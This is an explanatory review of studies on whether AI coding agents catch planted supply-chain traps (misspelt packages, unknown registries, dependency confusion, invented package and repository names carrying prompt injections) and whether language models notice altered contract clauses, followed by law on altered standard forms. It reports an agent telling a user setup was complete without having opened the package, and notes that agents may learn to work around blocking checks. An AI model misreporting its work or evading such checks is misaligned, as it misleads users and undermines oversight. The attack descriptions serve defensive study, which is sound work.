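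The researchers gave the projects to nine pairings of harness and model. Claude Code ran three Claude models, Copilot CLI ran two of those three, Codex CLI ran three GPT models, and Cursor selected its model automatically. The user always asked the agent to read the files, install everything the project needed and check that it worked, and never mentioned security. The researchers tested each pairing ten times on most traps. For the vulnerable version and four of the name traps, they tested each pairing on ten different packages, three times each.

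A run counted as a catch only if the agent avoided or reported the problem before installing. A warning afterwards didn't count, since the package's code might already have run. Bagmar and Saraf scored the runs mainly by applying fixed rules to the agent's commands and what it had installed. They also ran a few projects without traps, and no agent raised a false alarm.

The table shows the number of catches for six of the traps. One trap has two columns because Bagmar and Saraf placed the unknown registry on the same computer in some runs and on the internet in others.

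| Harness and model | Obvious misspelling (of 30) | Changed hyphen or dot (of 30) | Unknown registry on the same computer (of 10) | Unknown registry on the internet (of 10) | Unknown registry named inside the dependency file (of 10) | Vulnerable version (of 30) | Error message (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 29 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
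| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 30 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 30 | 29 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Cursor, automatic choice | 29 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

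The agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings. When the misspelling was in the project's dependency file instead of the README (the project's introductory notes), they caught it in all 270 runs. Names with a missing hyphen or a changed dot were harder, perhaps because every word is still spelt correctly. Each of the ten names in that group fooled at least one pairing of model and coding tool. Stronger models weren't consistently safer, since Haiku did better than Sonnet in Claude Code. A friendly explanation beside a misspelling also made agents more likely to miss it. Sonnet in Claude Code caught only 18 of 30 such cases, and Cursor caught 13.

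These name tests may understate the danger. The wrong names didn't exist on the registry, so any attempt to install them failed. In 68 of the 91 runs where an agent tried to install a wrong name, it noticed or reported the mistake afterwards. A real attacker's package would have installed normally, and the agent might have had no reason to recheck the name.

The agents were much worse at spotting untrusted sources. It is normal for a project to name an additional registry, and Bagmar and Saraf found the setting for this in more than 5,500 README files and 6,900 dependency files on GitHub. Only Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught the unknown registry every time in all three columns of the table. When it refused the registry that was on the same computer, it downloaded the package without installing it, read the code, and found that the package would collect passwords and keys. In a run that failed,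 Sonnet told the user that the set-up was complete without having opened the package.

Results for dependency confusion were more divided. Every pairing with Claude Code or Copilot CLI avoided the attack in all ten runs, while the Codex models and Cursor avoided it at most twice. Some agents avoided it without recognising it, because they installed the internal package separately to prevent version conflicts and this happened to keep the false package out.

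Agents also sometimes missed the threat after reading the altered text. Haiku often quoted the settings file that redirected downloads, but described it as harmless company infrastructure. Opus worked out what the same settings would do and refused.

In 270 runs, no pairing refused to install a version with a known flaw. Opus named the flaw after installing in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI, while the other seven pairings gave no warning. Calling all of these runs failures is a little harsh, because the user had asked for the project as its files described it, and an old version usually does no harm until the program uses the faulty part, so a warning after installation still leaves time to update. Giving no warning is harder to defend, especially when the agent has just received one. In a separate test on npm, which reports known flaws after installation, Opus passed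 the report on to the user in 20 of 20 cases and GPT-5.5 in 1 of 20.

Except in the tests that used ten packages, each trap was tested with a single example, so the exact rates could change with another package or web address.

### The same model in a different harness

Bagmar and Saraf changed only the harness in their test with the registry on the same computer, keeping the model and every file identical. Opus 4.8 caught the attack in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and in 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. With the registry on the internet, however, Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and in all 10 in Copilot CLI.

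Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command, which gives the model a chance to act on its doubts, and the second to Copilot CLI's standing instructions, which lead the model to question unfamiliar outside addresses. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment changes the whole harness at once, so it can't show which part mattered. There was also no person present during the runs to use the pause. A registry on the user's own computer is an ambiguous threat because developers often run one for legitimate reasons. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge this when they leave the local registry out of their tests of security prompts.

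A larger study casts some doubt on the value of a pause. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked three models to install copies of six research programs, with and without an approval step before each command. Some copies came with evidence of their origin, such as a signature, and some of that evidence came from the wrong issuer. In 1,920 trials, the models opened this evidence before installing only 9 times, and they never verified it. The approval step made no useful difference. Three stronger models, including Claude Fable 5, didn't verify anything in another 216 trials. Nobody had asked the models to check, and the copies contained no obvious trap, so the results show more about their habits than their ability.

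Other studies disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for programming agents, ran Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. Both completed 97.2% of comparable harmless tasks, but the share of attacks that succeeded against them differed by 39.3 percentage points. It also found that stronger models' results depended more on the harness. *Trojan Horse* (2026), a study of poisoned code repositories, concluded that the model mattered more. These studies used different attacks, and Bagmar and Saraf found that even which harness did better depended on the attack. A model's good score in one harness is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour in another.

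### Why did every agent refuse the error message?

In the error-message trap, the project's own code could stop when the agent tested it and show an error message with instructions to install another package. That package exists on PyPI but is unrelated to the project. Every pairing refused to install it in every run. Bagmar and Saraf conclude that agents are sceptical of instructions in program output but not of those in a README or a dependency file.

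This would be direct evidence of trust in a kind of document, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The error message suggested a package, whereas the project files that fooled the agents named a registry. The agents could also see that the error message contradicted something they trusted. The package was missing from both the dependency file and the README, and the project already contained the component reported as missing.

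Another trap supports this simpler explanation. In one project, the README and the dependency file gave conflicting package names, and every pairing caught the problem in every run. Agents normally follow both kinds of document, so the conflict itself seems to have alerted them. An unknown registry in an otherwise consistent project creates no such conflict. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to put the same request, with the same clues, once in an error message and once in a dependency file.

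Some related evidence does suggest that the document matters. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which open malicious instructions never succeeded against agents with strong defences. The same harmful content succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases when the researchers placed it in documentation that the agents reused.

Models may also have learned from training which details to treat as suspicious. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that security notices often mention misspelt package names, while additional registries mostly appear in harmless instructions. Whatever the cause, agents can't simply distrust dependency files, because they need these files to know what to install. An agent needs to know which registries the project is supposed to use, and it can't reliably learn that from an altered file.

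### Security prompts and automatic checks

The agents often failed to apply what they knew about package security before installing. Bagmar and Saraf describe a session in which Claude Opus 4.8 installed a package with a misspelt name at the user's request. When the user asked whether it had checked the package first, it listed the checks it should have made. The package turned out to be harmless. In a more systematic test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs. It identified the package in all ten when the user then casually asked for a security review, but the package's code had already run.

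Asking agents to be careful helped, but only with the risk that the request named. Bagmar and Saraf gave three Codex models increasingly specific instructions about checking package names and sources. The models caught the registry named inside the dependency file in 0% of runs without an instruction, and in 33%, 87% and 93% as the instructions became more specific. They still installed the vulnerable version every time. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to check versions for known flaws raised its refusals from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. Users would therefore have to think of every risk in advance, which is hard if they are using an agent to avoid reading the files.

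Bagmar and Saraf therefore wrote a program that inspects an installation command before Claude Code runs it. It compares package names with popular ones, checks whether each package exists and how old it is, and searches a database for known flaws in the requested version. It also looks at the sources named in the command and in any dependency file the command uses. If it finds a problem, it blocks the command and gives the agent the reason.

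The program caught ten of the eleven traps it was tested on, including the vulnerable version that every agent had missed. It missed the error message, because the recommended package was real and nothing in the command showed who had suggested it. The models caught that one every time, so the two defences complement each other. But Bagmar and Saraf designed the program with these traps in mind and didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. It also covers only one way of installing Python packages.

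False alarms could make such checks less useful. The program's name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI because their names differ from another package's by a single character. *TypoSmart* (2025), a paper on detecting typosquatting, reports that earlier tools raised an alarm roughly once in every 200 to 1,000 installations, and that this fell short of what customers expected. The program's rate of one in 200 is at the high end of that range, although it counts packages rather than installations. An agent may tolerate interruptions better than a person does, since it can read the reason and try again, but it may also learn to work around them.

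Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, applied a similar check to dependency files that agents write themselves. Before the agent saves the file, their program looks up every package, blocks nonexistent packages and outdated versions, and tells the agent what to change. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139. The models often wrote these versions from memory. For GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks for a project, both models did so, and the version was outdated in all 30 runs. They rarely made this mistake when they used installation tools that look up the current version.

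With the check in place, Opus ended on the newest version in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an older one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. This is good evidence that agents respond to a specific correction. But the newest version may not always be the right one. Both models sometimes chose an older version deliberately so that it would work with the rest of the project. A new release can also be dangerous, as version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp was. Attackers also published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package for connecting to language models, which users downloaded more than 119,000 times in under three hours, according to Bagmar and Saraf. A rule that always requires the latest version could have steered agents towards these releases.

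### Packages that don't exist

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these invented names so that people or agents who follow the recommendation install the attacker's code. Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024, and found 205,474 different invented names. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%.

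*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with five newer models and checked the names against the live registries in November. The models invented package names at rates of 3.6% to 5.0%, about the same as the best commercial models two years earlier. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could affect users of several companies' models.

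Few of these names have been registered. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 gained a real package within about six months, and Churilov could confirm malware in only one. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during that time. The names on it were no more likely to be registered than the others, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect from the list being public. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had carried malicious packages before the registries removed them.

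Churilov's models answered programming questions without looking anything up, but an agent can search the registry and often has the project's code to guide it. When Bagmar and Saraf gave their agents a project that used a well-known package but didn't list it, all seven models worked out the correct name in every run. Models can also avoid invented names that appear in a user's request. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a locally run programming model received ten requests that each named a made-up package. It proposed the exact name only once, though in three other cases it chose a similar name that the researchers also considered suspect.

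Slopsquatting overlaps with typosquatting because some invented names are close to real ones. More than half of the 104 shared names differ from a registered package by one character, but many others combine parts of real names or follow a common naming pattern. Durnas points out in *What is Slopsquatting?* that npm blocks new names that are too similar to existing ones, but that this doesn't stop names that aren't close to an existing one.

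Slopsquatting relies on a package name that sounds as if it ought to exist, so it can work even if the agent has never accepted an earlier version of the file. An altered dependency file instead exploits trust in a document that the project already uses. Comparing that file with its approved version can reveal a new line, but there is nothing to compare when an invented name was in the first version. Checking that the package exists works only until somebody registers the name, after which the agent has to find out who published it and when.

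An invented package name can still end up in a familiar document if people copy it. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced one case to October 2025, when a developer published 47 skills written by a language model. Skills are files of instructions for an agent to follow when doing a task. At least two included instructions to use react-codeshift, a package that didn't exist. Its name appears to blend those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other developers copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories.

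Eriksen published a harmless placeholder package called react-codeshift and tracked its downloads. Automated scanners usually download an unused package on its first day, and then downloads stop, but react-codeshift kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen thinks these came from agents following the copied instructions, which seems likely, although download counts don't identify who is downloading. The incident was accidental and harmed nobody, but an attacker could have exploited it.

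Deliberate cases are less certain. Durnas describes unused-imports, a malicious npm package whose name shortens that of a real tool. It still had 233 downloads a week in early February, and npm has since blocked it. The name fits the pattern of slopsquatting, but nobody can tell from the package whether its author was counting on mistakes by language models, hurried programmers or both.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) describes adversarial HalluSquatting, an attack that exploits the same weakness when agents fetch code repositories and skills rather than packages. Users often ask for a repository by its name alone, but its GitHub address also includes the owner's name. If the agent guesses the wrong owner, it may fetch a stranger's repository. Models invented addresses in up to 85% of requests for repositories and up to 100% of requests to install skills,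 depending on the model and the item requested. Recent projects are especially exposed because the models may not have been trained on them.

Spira and colleagues tested complete attacks on real products, using harmless stand-ins. The attacks succeeded in 20% to 65% of attempts against programming tools such as Cursor, Gemini CLI and Windsurf, and in 40% to 100% of attempts against general assistants such as OpenClaw. Each result comes from only 10 or 20 attempts. The researchers also chose items that models were likely to get wrong, so these rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

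HalluSquatting also differs from package slopsquatting in how it harms the user. A malicious package does harm through its own code, while the resources at the mistaken addresses in this study contained prompt injections that led the agent to misuse its own tools. Having the agent search for the item before fetching it substantially reduced the number of invented addresses, and the researchers suggest that applications should enforce this step instead of leaving it to the model.

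## Would a language model notice an altered clause in a standard contract?

An agent reviewing a contract has to judge from the text whether it says what such contracts usually say, because there is no registry of clauses to check, as there is for software packages. Most of the text is boilerplate that lawyers copy from templates and earlier deals. But Corbo (2026) notes in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* that real contracts often depart from their templates because the parties negotiated something different. A departure therefore doesn't prove that someone is attempting a trick, and the agent has to work out what each one does.

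Changing "shall" to "may" turns a duty into an option, and changing a number can shorten a deadline or raise a penalty. A missing clause can matter just as much. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites a dispute over a casino hotel in which the contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, the indirect losses that follow from a breach. The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than 20 times the contract fee. Nobody had tampered with the contract, but a reviewer who checked only the clauses on the page could easily have missed the gap.

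Models can also introduce such changes themselves when they extract clauses from a contract. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), an audit of these errors, sorts 41 clause types by what is hardest to verify in a model's answer. For 27 of them, the hardest thing to verify is whether the model changed the strength of an obligation or dropped a condition.

The evidence on whether models notice altered clauses again comes from laboratory tests without an attacker.

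### Planted flaws

Roy Choudhury and colleagues built their benchmark, CLAUSE, from two public collections. CUAD contains 510 commercial contracts in which legal experts have marked important clauses, and ContractNLI contains about 600 contracts, mostly non-disclosure agreements. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote more than 7,500 altered versions, with about three changes in each.

The changes fall into ten categories. Each combines one of five flaws (ambiguity, omission, misused terms, poor structure or inconsistency) with a conflict, either with another part of the contract or with the law. In a conflict within the contract, for example, one section may allow 45 days to pay an invoice while another charges late fees after 30.

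Four models had to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy, classify the conflict as internal or legal, and locate and explain the faulty passages. On the first task, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 90% to 96% of the altered contracts from CUAD (its recall), but only 48% to 50% of the CUAD contracts it flagged had been altered (its precision).

About half the documents in this part of the test were unaltered, so a program that always answered "yes" would have had 100% recall and about 50% precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to doing that. The table shows the results for one kind of flaw, inconsistencies within a CUAD contract. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the other three.

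| Model | Altered contracts flagged (recall) | Precision | Accuracy | Originals flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.7% | 38.4% | 34.5% | about 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.5% | 52.1% | 53.4% | about 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 48.2% | 47.1% | about 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 43.3% | 39.9% | about 88% |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged altered contracts more often than originals, and the difference was small. GPT-4o mini did much worse than guessing. A model that overlooked the changes would flag both groups equally often, so something else about the files must have influenced GPT-4o mini's answers.

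The question may also have contributed to false alarms. The models could answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the document contained any discrepancy. A long commercial contract may well contain an accidental inconsistency, so "yes" could be a fair answer for an original too. The models also apparently judged each document separately, with nothing to compare it with. Roy Choudhury and colleagues write that they supplied both original and altered documents for this task, but their published prompt contains only one document.

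The models also did poorly on the other two tasks. When they had to label a flaw as either internal or legal, they were right in 47% to 64% of cases on the CUAD contracts. In the third task, other language models graded the explanations at about 4 out of 5 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. Even the best model cited the right law less than 14% of the time. An agent's confident explanation of a clause is therefore weak evidence that it has understood the problem.

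The benchmark is easier than real contract review in one respect, because the model that filtered the planted flaws had instructions to reject any that were subtle, open to interpretation or recognisable only with legal expertise. Three language-processing researchers then checked a quarter of the flaws, and a legal expert confirmed only that the categories were realistic. The benchmark also leaves out many important changes. If someone doubles a notice period and the contract remains consistent and lawful, there is no contradiction to find, but the user may be much worse off.

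CLAUSE shows that four models, all now old, were poor at screening contracts for fairly obvious flaws. It doesn't show how well a current model would do, or how well any model would do if it were given the standard version along with the altered one.

### Finding the clause

A model can't notice that a clause has changed unless it finds the clause. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this step with 19 models on 102 contracts from CUAD. The models were asked to copy out the sentences relevant to each of 41 types of clause or answer "no related clause". GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had the best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, at about 0.64 out of 1. An answer counted as correct only if it included the whole passage experts had marked, so some failures were partial answers.

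GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 on easy items such as the governing law. Both it and Gemma 3 12B, an open model, scored close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice period for stopping a renewal. These clauses are rare, but Liu and colleagues point out that they carry high risks. The models were therefore worst at finding some of the clauses where an unnoticed change would do the most harm.

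Some models often said that a clause was missing when it was there. GPT-4.1 did this in 7% of cases where the contract had a relevant clause, and a compressed version of the small model Qwen3 8B did it in 31%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did it in only 1%, but it often made the opposite mistake. Its published scores imply that it returned a passage for roughly half the questions where the right answer was "no related clause", compared with about a fifth for GPT-4.1. This would be a problem if somebody had deleted a clause, because a model that returns the nearest similar passage won't report that the clause is missing.

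### Longer contracts and newer models

The models in both of those tests date from 2025 or earlier. Sante, Lima and colleagues (2026) published a newer test in *ContraVis*, but they also used GPT-4.1. They planted five contradictions in each of four CUAD contracts. The model found three in each of the two shorter contracts (15 and 31 pages), but only one in each of the two longer ones (47 and 55 pages).

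Conflicting clauses can be far apart in a long contract, so Sante and colleagues built a system that links paragraphs if one refers to the other or if their embeddings are similar. The model receives these links along with the text. With the links, GPT-4.1 found 15 of the 20 contradictions instead of 8, but false alarms rose from 6 to 13. One of three lawyers who tried the system noticed that it sometimes mistook an exception to a rule for a contradiction. Four contracts are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that length was part of the problem. Sante and colleagues note that no public benchmark contains contradictions that arose naturally in whole contracts.

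*XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) tests a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, alongside open models. The test uses template contracts that the Japan Patent Office and Japan's economy ministry publish with alternative clauses and an official commentary. Each of the 93 items gives the model one clause, either the standard version or an official variant, and asks it to advise a start-up on the risks. The score is the share of the commentary's points that the answer covers. Opus 5.5 covered 47.5%, and the open models covered 17% to 27%. Shin's own model, an open one adapted to Japanese law, did worst on clauses that favoured the other side.

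Many of the points concern the consequences of a clause, which a model can miss even if it reads every word correctly, so Opus 5.5's score does not show that it overlooks half of all altered clauses. In an item about a trademark licence, for example, the commentary includes a warning that misuse by the licensee could lead to cancellation of the trademark. Opus 5.5 mentioned this, while Shin's model gave only general advice about licences. The score may be too generous, though, because Opus 5.5 also extracted the points from the commentary and graded the answers.

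Shin also tried to improve contract review by training a model on 322 otherwise sound clauses with planted one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party. The training didn't help the model explain the official clauses. It covered 24.2% of the commentary's points, compared with 24.0% before. Success on benchmarks with planted flaws, such as CLAUSE, may not carry over to real contracts either.

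None of these studies tested the commercial review products that law firms buy.

### What models expect a contract to say

Courts sometimes have to decide what a contract would have said about something it doesn't mention. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested whether the rest of the text contains the answer. They took three contracts from American court files, hid a clause in each rather than altering it, and invented a dispute that the clause would have settled. Readers chose among four outcomes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

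One contract was between a talent agency and a musician. The hidden clause let the agency keep its commission if a concert didn't take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. In the invented dispute, the musician had cancelled after a fall, and readers had to say whether the agency was still entitled to its commission.

Six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were right 88% of the time across the three contracts. The 48 lawyers and judges, who had a median of 18.5 years in practice, were right 59% of the time, and 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time. The difference between the two human groups was not statistically significant.

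The comparison between people and models used only three contracts, but the models did almost as well on a larger set, choosing the right outcome 87% of the time for 119 recent contracts from American securities filings. Companies filed 112 of these after GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had finished training, and both models did as well on those as on the whole set. So although these two models may have been recalling particular texts with the altered riddles, here they had strong expectations about contracts they had never seen.

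Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one third from the wording of the particular contract. A test without the contract gives a similar figure. When the models saw only the contract's title and the dispute, they were right 68% of the time, 43 points better than guessing. With the contract, they were 63 points better than guessing.

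Such expectations are less useful when the parties agreed to something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman had a model sort the 119 hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual legal or commercial rule. The six models were right about 94% of the time on clauses that followed the rule and 60% on clauses that reversed it. All six missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a usual rule. One let a licensee pass on its rights to anyone without asking the licensor. On two of the five, all six models chose the same wrong answer. If models also share expectations when they review contracts, asking a second model to check the first will help least with the most unusual clauses.

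An attacker could benefit if a model sees an unusual term but still answers according to the usual one. Experience can mislead people in a similar way. Lawyers did worse than the public on a dispute over bottles that a drinks company had forecast it would need but never formally ordered. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong assumed the common arrangement, in which the company had to pay only for signed orders, but a hidden clause also covered forecasts.

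Other evidence suggests that models do use the text of the particular contract. For the talent agency, the models' accuracy was barely above guessing when they saw only the title, while the leading models exceeded 90% when they had the text. In a separate set of 145 agreements, Arbel and Hoffman also looked at disputes that models mostly got wrong without the contract. Reading the contract raised accuracy on these from 26% to 49%. The text corrected many wrong expectations, but 49% is still about the level of guessing because the questions were yes-or-no.

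In another test, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the three original contracts to favour the opposite party and asked the same questions. The models' predictions moved in the direction of the new text, and the share scored as correct fell from 88% to 60%. Yet Arbel and Hoffman also call the models "excessively obstinate" here. It isn't clear whether a correct answer in this test meant the original term or its reverse. The share of predictions that didn't follow the rewritten contract was 60% if it meant the original and 40% if it meant the reverse.

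But predicting a hidden clause is a different task from noticing a visible one, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that models would miss 40% of unusual terms in a contract review. If the clause is hidden, it makes sense for the model to rely on what such contracts usually say, and a wrong guess about an unusual term doesn't show that it misread anything. In a review, the model only has to read the clause and give it more weight than its expectation.

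Strong expectations could even help a model notice an altered clause, since a reader who knows what a licence normally says about passing on rights is more likely to be surprised by a clause that says the opposite. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by putting the hidden clauses back into the same 119 contracts and asking the models to review them. The researchers already know which five clauses none of the models expected.

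### Comparing a contract with its template

A model that also has the standard version can check the contract against it instead of relying on its expectations. If the two texts are nearly identical, an ordinary word-by-word comparison will list every difference, and the model only has to judge what each one means. But negotiation may change so much of the wording that the list is too long to be useful.

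Corbo describes a 2024 method by Narendra and colleagues that compares meanings instead. The program splits each clause of the template into separate points and uses a language model to test whether the contract still implies each one. For example, if the template requires a supplier to deliver within 30 days and pay a penalty for delays, but the contract omits the penalty, the second point fails. The program then repeats the test in the opposite direction, to see whether the template implies everything in the contract's clause. This catches additions, such as a new exception for delays caused by subcontractors. The program also extracts the passage behind each answer so a person can check it.

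This method avoids two difficulties in the CLAUSE test, because the model works from the standard terms and answers many narrow questions instead of one vague one. It can detect a missing clause or a change that leaves the contract consistent and lawful. But each answer depends on the model finding the right passage and reading its conditions correctly. Corbo gives no figures for how often the method misses a change.

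The program also looks up cross-references, since another section may limit a clause that matches the template. It can save departures from the template in a library of approved terms, so reviewers don't have to examine the same negotiated change again. This is safe only if someone actually approved the change the first time and the program checks that the new clause means the same as the saved one.

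Amendments cause a further problem because they are often separate documents, so a contract can match its template word for word even though a later amendment replaces one of its clauses. In the system Corbo describes, a model summarises the amendments, extracts the relevant changes and writes an updated version of the main contract. The comparison then depends on that version being correct. If the model drops a condition while writing it, the omission could look like a change the parties had agreed.

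## Who is bound when an altered standard form is accepted?

If an agent overlooks an altered clause and its user signs the contract, the clause normally binds the user. Contract law starts from a duty to read, so people who sign a document accept its terms even if they haven't read them. Otherwise, anyone could escape an inconvenient promise by claiming not to have noticed it.

The rule is harder to defend for contracts of adhesion, the standard forms that one side drafts and the other can only take or leave. Reading such a form carefully achieves little if the seller won't change it. Courts still enforce most of these contracts because mass trade would be difficult if every customer negotiated, but they have set limits.

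The limits depend partly on who tricked whom. A company can bury a harsh term in its own form and hope that customers won't read it, or a customer can change a term in the company's form, send it back, and hope that the company won't reread it. The customer in the first case at least knows that somebody else wrote the document, while the company in the second thinks it already knows what the document says.

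### Terms that hardly anyone reads

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. A minority this small seems unlikely to make sellers offer fair terms, although some economists had argued that a minority of careful readers would be enough, since sellers don't want to lose their business. Opening a licence takes almost no effort, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is reading and understanding it.

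In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join an invented social network called NameDrop. An average adult would need 15 to 17 minutes to read its terms of service, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. The terms included sharing users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and handing over a first-born child as payment. Nearly all participants (98%) missed these clauses. People who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms, both when they signed up and when the terms changed.

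People may read a mortgage more carefully than the terms of a social network. But a real company got a similar result when it put a clause in its software licence offering a $1,000 prize to attentive readers. According to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, four months passed before anyone noticed the clause and claimed the money.

Customers who discover a buried term may not object to it. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, describes experiments in which people considered a car loan. The lender had promised no fees, but the terms and conditions added a $3 fee to each payment. According to the review, people tend to defer to the fine print even when it contradicts an explicit promise.

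American courts can refuse to enforce a buried term in several ways, including under section 211(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The Restatement is an influential summary of American contract law, but it has no force until a court adopts it. Under section 211(3), a standard term is not part of the agreement if the drafter has reason to believe that the other side would have refused the deal if they had known about the term. A drafter may have reason to believe this if the term is bizarre or oppressive, or if it cancels something the two sides expressly agreed to. The fee hidden in a "no fees" loan would be a good candidate for exclusion. Relatively few courts have adopted the section, and they have mostly applied it to insurance policies.

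Unconscionability is a more widely accepted defence. Courts usually look for unfairness both in how the contract came about, for instance because the customer had no real choice or the term was hidden, and in what the term does. Neither rule helps much against a term that is unusual but not outrageous. If a supplier's form doubles the normal notice period, a court may well find this neither bizarre nor oppressive, and the customer is then bound by it.

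Online, a customer can also argue that the seller never gave proper notice of the terms. *Electronic Contracting*, by the American law firm Proskauer, cites a ruling that the duty to read is not a duty to "ferret out" terms behind inconspicuous links. Such cases depend on details of page design. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares two recent appeals over clauses that sent disputes to private arbitration instead of court. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, a divided court held that the link to the terms was not conspicuous enough to bind the customer. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, another court enforced the clause against the customer.

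### The lawyer who retyped a release

In the Sixth Circuit case *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), the company was the party that didn't read the document. John Hand, a lawyer, lost his job at Dayton-Hudson in 1982 after 15 years. The company offered him $38,000 to sign a release giving up any claims against it. Hand thought his employment contract already entitled him to the money. He typed a new release that gave up all claims "except as to claims of age discrimination and breach of contract".

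Hand's version was identical to the original except for the changes that limited what he gave up. He used the same type and model of typewriter, kept the paragraphs, headings and punctuation, and attached the outline of his benefits in the same way. The company's representative signed it without noticing the changes. The following year, Hand sued for age discrimination and breach of contract.

The court held that Hand had committed fraud by not telling the company about his changes. He hadn't made a false statement, but under Michigan law, staying silent can be fraud when the circumstances require a person to speak. The duty to read didn't help him either, because it does not apply when the person seeking to enforce the contract caused the other side's failure to read by "some stratagem, trick, or artifice". Hand had retyped the release so that the company's representative would not expect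 a change.

The court then had to choose a remedy. Rescission cancels a contract, while reformation rewrites the document to match what the deceived party thought it said. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reformation*, the innocent party can seek either. Cancelling the release would have cost Hand the $38,000 but left him free to sue, whereas reformation held him to a promise he had never intended to make.

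Hand argued that reformation requires both sides to have made the same mistake, and that they had never agreed on the company's version. The court replied that Michigan law also allows it when one side is mistaken and the other has acted fraudulently, if the evidence is clear and convincing. It restored the original meaning, and Hand's claims failed. One of the three judges agreed about the fraud but doubted that Michigan law allowed the court to rewrite the release. He accepted the result because Hand was a lawyer whom his former client had a right to rely on, and because Hand had never offered to return the money.

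This ruling doesn't make it fraud to edit another party's form. If Hand had marked his changes, he would have made a counteroffer, and a company that signed it unread would have had little basis for complaint.

### The customer who rewrote his bank's terms

Dmitry Agarkov, a Russian customer, had more success with a similar trick. In 2008, he received a credit card offer from the bank Tinkoff Credit Systems. According to The Moscow Times' *Man Who Outwitted Bank Ends $700K Lawsuit*, he noticed that the fine print set the interest rate at 45%, although the bank's booklet advertised 12.9%. He spent six months writing his own version, with no interest and no fees. He also set up a website with an address similar to the bank's to make his version more convincing.

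The Moscow Times reported that the new terms also required the bank to pay him 3 million rubles if it changed the agreement and 6 million if it cancelled it. The bank's staff signed the contract without noticing the changes and sent him a card. The newspaper's reports differ on whether the form was paper or electronic.

In 2010, the bank sued Agarkov for 45,000 rubles in debt, fees and penalties. A court upheld his version of the contract and ordered him to pay only the 19,000 rubles he had borrowed. Agarkov then sued the bank for 24 million rubles, claiming that it had changed the terms six times and then cancelled the agreement. His penalty clauses set 3 million rubles for each change and 6 million for cancelling, which adds up to 24 million.

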